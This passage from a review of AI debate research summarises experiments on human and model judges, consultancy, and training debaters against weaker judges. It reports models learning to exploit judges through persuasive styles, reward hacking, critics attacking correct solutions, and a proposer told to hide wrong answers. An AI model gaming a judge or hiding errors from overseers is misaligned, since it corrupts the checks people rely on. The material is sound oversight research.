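In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). The accuracy of the 80 people who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

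The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only 92 people, its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, the score rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about 10 points is a better estimate, and with the larger sample, the final score is clearly better than guessing.

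Among the 324 people who read a debate, 35% of those who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, and 16% of those who were right at first switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant moved people away from the right answer at about the same rate as towards it.

### How much the starting point explains

Most of the AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly. The table shows results for the five proprietary models when they judged without instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

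| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (324) | 48.5 | 58.6 | 35 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 43 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 30 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 63 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 43 | 0 |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2 changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about 6 points, which was close to significant (p = 0.068).

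The last two columns show that three of the five models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and all five abandoned a smaller share of their right ones. Suppose a judge started with 85 of 100 answers right and changed its mind at the same rates as people. It would correct about 5 of its 15 wrong answers and abandon about 13 of its 85 right ones, ending with about 77 right, so by the usual measure debate would have harmed it.

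This shows that "people gained and models did not" is a poor summary, because the two started so far apart. It does not show that the models are better than people at evaluating arguments. Each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct, so the correction rates are rough, and a model that has learned a fact is harder to mislead about it than a person who has guessed.

Carro and colleagues also ran a condition with similar starting points. They instructed each AI judge to hold either the true or the false broader belief, which lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%.

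| Judge | All, before (%) | All, after (%) | False belief, before (%) | False belief, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (324) | 48.5 | 58.6 | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 60.9 | 18 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 | 60.1 | 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 | 53.8 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 13 | 8 |

From this lower start, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points, about as much as people. Neither had gained anything without a planted belief, so their high starting point there may explain the whole difference between these two models and people. The other three models did not improve significantly, even with room to improve.

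However, a planted belief is a poor substitute for human ignorance. The models' average of 50% combines judges who were nearly always right with judges who were nearly always wrong, and most reported confidence above 80. People's confidence averaged about 60. They were also much less consistent, with their broader belief matching their specific answer 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models.

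The models also had conflicting instructions, both to respond authentically from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following instructions rather than failing to weigh the arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy stayed stable, but accuracy within its two planted groups changed substantially. Consultancy narrowed the gap between them, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% for those with the false one. Debate widened the gap, most clearly when the researchers asked afterwards about a related pair of statements on the same topic. Accuracy on that pair rose from 89% to 96% with the true belief and fell from 15% to 6% with the false one. A debate gives every judge an argument for what it already believes, and this model seems to have used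 that argument.

Confidence was also a better indicator of accuracy for human judges than for AI judges. Human answers with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers in the same sample. In the panels of AI judges with planted beliefs, judges were more confident when their answer matched the belief, so those with a false belief were less confident when they gave the right answer.

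### Small models that followed the order of the arguments

The three small open models did worse after the debate even without planted beliefs. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a statistically significant decline. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but those declines were not statistically significant.

Most of the loss of accuracy came from the order of the speeches. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%, yet its confidence stayed above 93 in every condition. Qwen showed the same tendency with planted beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect.

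A judge that favours whatever comes first gets little from good arguments, as the deliberation hypothesis describes. These results also count against the idea that a wide knowledge gap between judge and debaters is the main obstacle. Before the debates, the small models knew more of the answers than people did, so they were closer to the debaters on these questions, yet only the people gained from the debates.

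The comparison is not decisive, because people had more room to improve than the AI judges and differ from them in many ways besides their distance from the debaters. The questions also test knowledge of single facts, so people may have improved because the debates told them things they did not know, as in the QuALITY experiments. They might do less well on a long proof or program.

### Juries of people and juries of models

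To test juries of people, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took the majority of each group's separate answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The final scores are about what we would expect from majority voting. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time.

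Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, 127 people talked about the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

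Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did no better. With planted beliefs, three copies gained about 3 points from voting, but the gain was not significant. When they had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the models or the profiles made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help under any method. This fits the theoretical warning that a larger jury cannot correct an error its members share.

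### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

Most of Carro and colleagues' participants probably did not care much about exascale computing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead studied people with strong views. From 650 Americans, they selected 34 who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

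The judges assessed 121 claims with known answers, including one that talking can produce droplets that stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could ask questions but could not open the sources. Each method produced 448 sessions.

| Percentage of answers right | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
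|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics' were only 4.7 points higher. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by 7 points. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy but raised that of sceptics. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 60% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39% of sceptics.

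Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

The comparison between the two methods is biased towards debate, though. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debate sessions is more trustworthy because it compares the same judges before and after, but unselected people might improve less.

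AI judges matched these people's accuracy. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when Rahman and colleagues gave it the demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the profile. It is not obvious why taking on a person's beliefs, including false ones, should make a model more accurate, and Carro and colleagues found no such benefit from planted beliefs.

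These are final scores, so they do not measure how much the AI judges learned from the debates. GPT-4o was also judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters.

GPT-4o without a profile gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% of cases if their errors were unrelated. The errors of GPT-4o and the human judges therefore overlapped only modestly, which is some reason to keep testing juries that combine people and models.

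Humans may be better judges than models when nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked judges to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

### People who know what the model thinks

In assigned-side debate, the judge does not know which answer the model would give if asked directly, though a real supervisor often would. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people see the answer of a model they know is usually right.

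In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, whose first answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each option, which amounts to a debate with one speech per side.

The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it without reading the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted its answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

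Reading both arguments changed which questions people got right. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy comparison, so it needs repeating. The same readers had a worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329. Seeing both sides seems to have made people less likely to defer to the model, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

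The main experiment in the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), had no debate but gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted it. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

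Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. People who answered the MMLU questions correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy would no longer do better than the model alone once the model knew everything the person knew.

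Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Michael, Khan and Rahman and their colleagues had compared debate with assigned consultants. Elasky and colleagues tested a method that beat open consultancy, but they used AI judges.

### Fact-checkers who needed evidence more than arguments

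Debate did worse than a simpler aid in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

The fact-checker had low confidence on 280 of the sentences and judged only 60.5% of them correctly. People did better on these sentences, so Jain and colleagues tested which form of AI help would improve their judgments further. They compared nine forms of help against no help, using different people for each.

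In the debate condition, people saw two reports from the fact-checker, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was not. Each report contained search results, quotations, reasoning and a verdict, but no rebuttal of the other report. In another condition, people saw one set of search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict.

The quotations and search results were the only help that significantly raised people's accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They raised it from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. A full report with a verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right, but people also followed wrong verdicts, and the two effects cancelled out.

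Debate avoided that harm but also lost the benefit. People did about as well with it as with no help, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. They did significantly worse with debate than with quotations and search results. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the two reports, which together were twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for both sides, so the result is weak evidence about a well-run debate with replies. It does match the QuALITY experiments, in which quotations helped people but adding arguments often did not help further.

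Jain and colleagues got the best overall result by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority verdict of people who had seen the quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

The value of AI help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, quotations no longer measurably affected accuracy, and full reports with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues did not report a debate condition for these more experienced judges.

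## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's verdicts

In most debate experiments, the debaters don't change during the experiment. When a developer trains the debaters with the judge's verdicts as rewards, they keep changing towards whatever the judge rewards. A method that helps the judge in a test can therefore fail after a few hundred training steps.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts can make the judge less accurate even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, except that it accepts 90% of all answers written in one persuasive style. Half of the model's answers are correct in either style, and 2% use the persuasive one. The judge is then right about 84% of the time. But it accepts 90% of the persuasive answers and only 55% of the others, so training makes the persuasive style more common. If every answer eventually uses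 that style and half are still correct, the judge is right only half the time.

A critic can be more useful in training than a test suggests. In a test, the proposer has finished its answer before the critic speaks, so the critic can only help the judge evaluate it. In training, a critic that exposes a persuasive style also removes the extra reward that style earns, so the proposer has less reason to adopt it. The same critic might add almost nothing in a test at the start of training, when hardly any answers use the style.

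Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped several judges in tests, but they warn that better verdicts do not guarantee a better or more robust model after training. It is also unclear from their results whether developers should train with full debates or only with the critic's opening statement.

### Training against a judge without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Wang saw a similar pattern with separate judges, though it was weaker when the judges were more accurate.

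The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also misled models that had no part in producing them. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them, and training against the panel did not solve the problem. A diverse jury therefore gave only partial protection against judge exploitation, though some theorists recommend it for that purpose.

It is less clear that training has the same effect on human judges. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLHF can teach models to write convincing but wrong answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later found that in the reading-comprehension part of that work, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so training on those questions could only teach the model to persuade. The re-examination reran only one version of this set-up,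 with a newer model and some corrections. In that rerun, training greatly improved the model's accuracy, reversing the original result.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (August 2026), tested whether a critic can prevent this decline. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge instead of human raters. "Reward hacking" means raising the reward without doing the task better, and judge exploitation is one form of it.

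The experiment trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

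Each debate had three steps:

1. The proposer reasoned in private, then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private, and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct.

The judge repeated the third step eight times. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the answer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles with the same weights, so every batch trained it both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

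Earlier training runs by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers and measured whether the judge chose correctly. The DeepMind researchers instead measured how often the proposer's own answers were right. They explain in an accompanying post that after training, a developer would discard everything in the debate except the proposer's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on that answer.

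For comparison, they trained the same model in two other ways, one using the judge without a critic and the other using true answers as the reward. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on the held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate raised the score from 72.6 to 74.7, a gain of 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7 (77.3 − 72.6). It therefore recovered about 45% of the performance gap.

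That percentage is uncertain because the researchers ran the training on true answers only once, while they pooled three runs without a critic and four with one. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if another run on true answers had peaked one point higher, or 57% if it had peaked one point lower. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

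### Why a stable judge matters more than the higher peak

The researchers could find each method's peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains on questions whose answers nobody can check sees the reward but not the accuracy. Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so such a developer would have had no signal to stop. If a model is trained for too long, its accuracy could fall by far more than two points.

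With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the facts also remained stable for much longer, whereas it fell steadily without a critic. Debate thus made the choice of stopping point less important, which helps a developer who has no answer key for choosing one.

Debate took longer to reach its peak because the DeepMind researchers made the training updates four times smaller to keep the two roles in balance, and because only half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems. They do not know why the judge's accuracy held up, or why the proposer stopped short of the level reached with true answers.

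The transcripts partly explain this result. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add text aimed at influencing the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained one such tactic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although nobody had changed the judge. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not adopt the same tactics late in training, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

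This complicates the deliberation hypothesis, because the same judge checked arguments carefully in one setting and carelessly in the other. Its ability to deliberate was therefore not fixed. Training could reduce that ability by changing what the judge read, and the critic seems to have helped preserve it.

Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic made the results worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, but the model exploited the judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics. The short steps did not help the judge much without an opponent to point out the faulty one.

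The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training with the judge's rewards overrode this instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the normal runs. Solving the problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that learned to deceive during earlier training may be harder to correct than one following an instruction to deceive.

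### A judge that could not reason

In another set of runs, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, the judge could rarely solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model exploited this weakened judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply slowed it further.

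With the reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The reply did not fully restore the judge's performance. Its Matthews correlation started lower than the normal judge's and then fell at about the same rate. Adding a reply for the normal judge had made no difference.

The result partly supports the deliberation hypothesis. Most experiments weaken the judge by substituting a smaller model, which also knows less. This experiment kept the same model, with the same knowledge, but gave it less opportunity to reason, and debate protected it less well. However, the change also made the judge worse at solving problems, which widened the capability gap.

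However, the strict form of the hypothesis does not fit these results, because even the weakened judge did better with a critic than without one. Without a reply, the critic often made confident false accusations, and the judge was easily swayed. The transcripts suggest that the reply helped by making the judge pay more attention to the mathematics. Debaters can therefore do some of the judge's deliberating for it, but the researchers disliked the exaggerated style that both sides had learned.

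Experiments without debate also suggest that a judge's reasoning matters in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of various sizes to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then trained three models on the judges' scores and used gpt-oss-120b to rate the results.

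Models learned to exploit every judge that answered immediately, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges took longer to exploit. Models trained on the scores of reasoning judges earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b. Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9, while the same-sized judge that answered immediately scored 87.0.

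But when Liu and colleagues read the highly rated answers, they found that the models had learned a formula that also fooled the larger model and even GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses too. Reasoning made the judges harder to exploit in simple ways, but the high ratings do not show that the models gave better answers.

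### A critic that knew the right verdict

The DeepMind researchers wondered whether their critic had stopped improving because it could not find the errors or because it could not convince the judge of them. They trained critics on true labels, using solutions from a fixed model. They rewarded one critic for correctly deciding whether a solution was right. They rewarded another when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

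The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, while the second improved only slowly. Both started from the same model, so an inability to recognise wrong answers does not explain the difference.

This is some of the more direct evidence for the deliberation hypothesis. It resembles the logic puzzle results in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, where the honest debater often identified the flaw but the judge failed to use it. If good information were enough, a critic that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones should soon have learned to pass on what it knew.

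The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they have tested. The judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial judgment, or its verdicts may have varied too much for the critic to learn from them. A third possibility is that the critic's explanations were poor. The researchers did not study these transcripts closely, and they warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable.

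Stubbornness in the judge would have benefits as well as drawbacks. In the main experiment, the critic learned to complain about minor ambiguities in a problem's wording, and these complaints rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts. A judge that was easier to persuade might have accepted more false criticisms as well as more true ones.

The judge also had to do more in this experiment than in debate theory, where it only has to settle whether one step is wrong. It had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. After finding a flaw, the judge might therefore have had to solve the problem itself.

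### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long critiques whether or not they were sound. The critic also benefited from going second, because it could tailor its objections to a finished solution, while the proposer had to anticipate them.

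The researchers therefore told the critic to write no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for exceeding the limit. They did not limit private reasoning. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

A word limit can also prevent a good critic from explaining an error that takes more than 150 words to describe. If the critic cannot convince the judge, the proposer earns a reward for the error. The safeguard may therefore fail on the subtle mistakes that a weak judge most needs help with. The DeepMind researchers think that judge exploitation is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players, and they are looking for less restrictive methods.

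Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received no reward for agreeing. The DeepMind researchers accept this in principle, comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth, but they say its exaggerated appeals to the judge do not inspire confidence.

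### Higher accuracy alongside judge exploitation

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The proposer became more accurate during training, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Carro and colleagues conclude from such work that debate is promising for training but that preventing exploitation is still an unsolved problem.

Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, or another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied. With the Llama judge, debate produced a more accurate proposer than training on the judge's verdicts without debate, but a less accurate one than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods did about equally well because that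 judge made almost no mistakes at the start.

After about 50 steps of the longer debate, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Even so, the proposer continued to improve.

This is possible because training depends on whether correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones, not directly on how often the judge is right. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 35% of the time, but a correct answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. That may be what happened in DeepMind's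 runs without a word limit.

The two groups' results therefore differ less than their headlines suggest. Both found that an unrestricted critic exploited the judge and that debate produced a more accurate proposer than training on a weaker judge alone. DeepMind limited the length of the critique and never gave the critic a final reply. Wells and colleagues partly blame the advantage of speaking last and the lack of a reward for honest criticism.

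The dispute is mainly about what the gain in accuracy means. The DeepMind researchers point out that Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of these problems and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues made the problems harder by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. If so, the proposer may have learned to fit its solutions within the limit rather than to solve new problems. DeepMind's problems left room for improvement without such a limit.

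The objection weakens the evidence that debate taught the proposer mathematics, but it does not account for the critic's behaviour, because DeepMind saw something similar on harder problems. Wells and colleagues are cautious about their results. The published comparison comes from a single run of each method, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline. They also say that suitable problems are hard to find, since developers have already trained models heavily on many of the problem sets with reliable answers.

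### Selecting the best answers instead of training

Training is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, looked for a cheaper way to predict its effects. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and only the one the judge rates highest is kept. Choosing from more answers optimizes more strongly for the judge's ratings, much as further training would.

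For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 replies to each critique. That comes to more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500 per question. The judge rated every combination, after which the researchers could calculate the effect of any amount of selection. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1, the worst, to 50, the chance that best-of-n selects the one with rank k is

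(k ÷ 50)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ 50)ⁿ

The solution the judge likes most has a 2% chance of being selected with n = 1 and an 18% chance with n = 10. The researchers reversed the calculation for the critic, favouring critiques that lowered the judge's rating of the solution.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge. The 28 questions covered programming, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy, so judge exploitation occurred without any training. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

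Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, and it reduced the exploitation on programming and proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think, without a debate, worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

Instructions alone made the critic useful, and pushing it to win by selecting stronger critiques added no measurable benefit. This is a problem for the case for debate as a contest, because an ordinary, fixed critic would be simpler to use and less likely to learn to exploit the judge.

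In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The results may differ because a proposer in training has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-10 selection gives it only ten. Neither result is firm, because DeepMind gives few details of those runs and Arcadia Alignment says its question set was too small to reveal a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

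Best-of-N also cannot show a tactic spreading from one question to another, because it treats each question separately. The DeepMind researchers found signs that such spreading matters. When they trained on a fifth of their problems, a model rewarded with true answers did much worse on new problems, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less of its ability to earn reward from the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model may therefore learn to exploit the judge on a few questions and then do so on many others.

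The set-up differed from real training in two other ways that affect the judge. The main judge answered with a single token and did not reason, so it had little chance to check anything. The critic could not reason in private, and it often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt the critic.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

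At a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou presented what they describe as the first complete attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate. In that protocol, the prover splits a claim into sub-claims and the estimator gives each one a probability.

The experiment used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. The estimator and the prover both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After every round, the estimator learned from larger models' judgments of whether each sub-claim was true. The prover learned after every fifth round, with rewards for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

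The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

The results support the abstract's statement that debaters settled into uninformative strategies, but not the alternative it gives, that they learned to exploit the estimator, because the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and not merely from small models. But they list model size among the likely causes, and they kept the debates too short to contain the hidden flaws that the protocol is meant to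 defeat.

The experiment shows that a protocol's guarantees are of little use if the debaters cannot play it well enough to learn from the rewards. A weak judge probably did not cause this failure, because the models that judged the final claims, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, were far more capable than the debaters.
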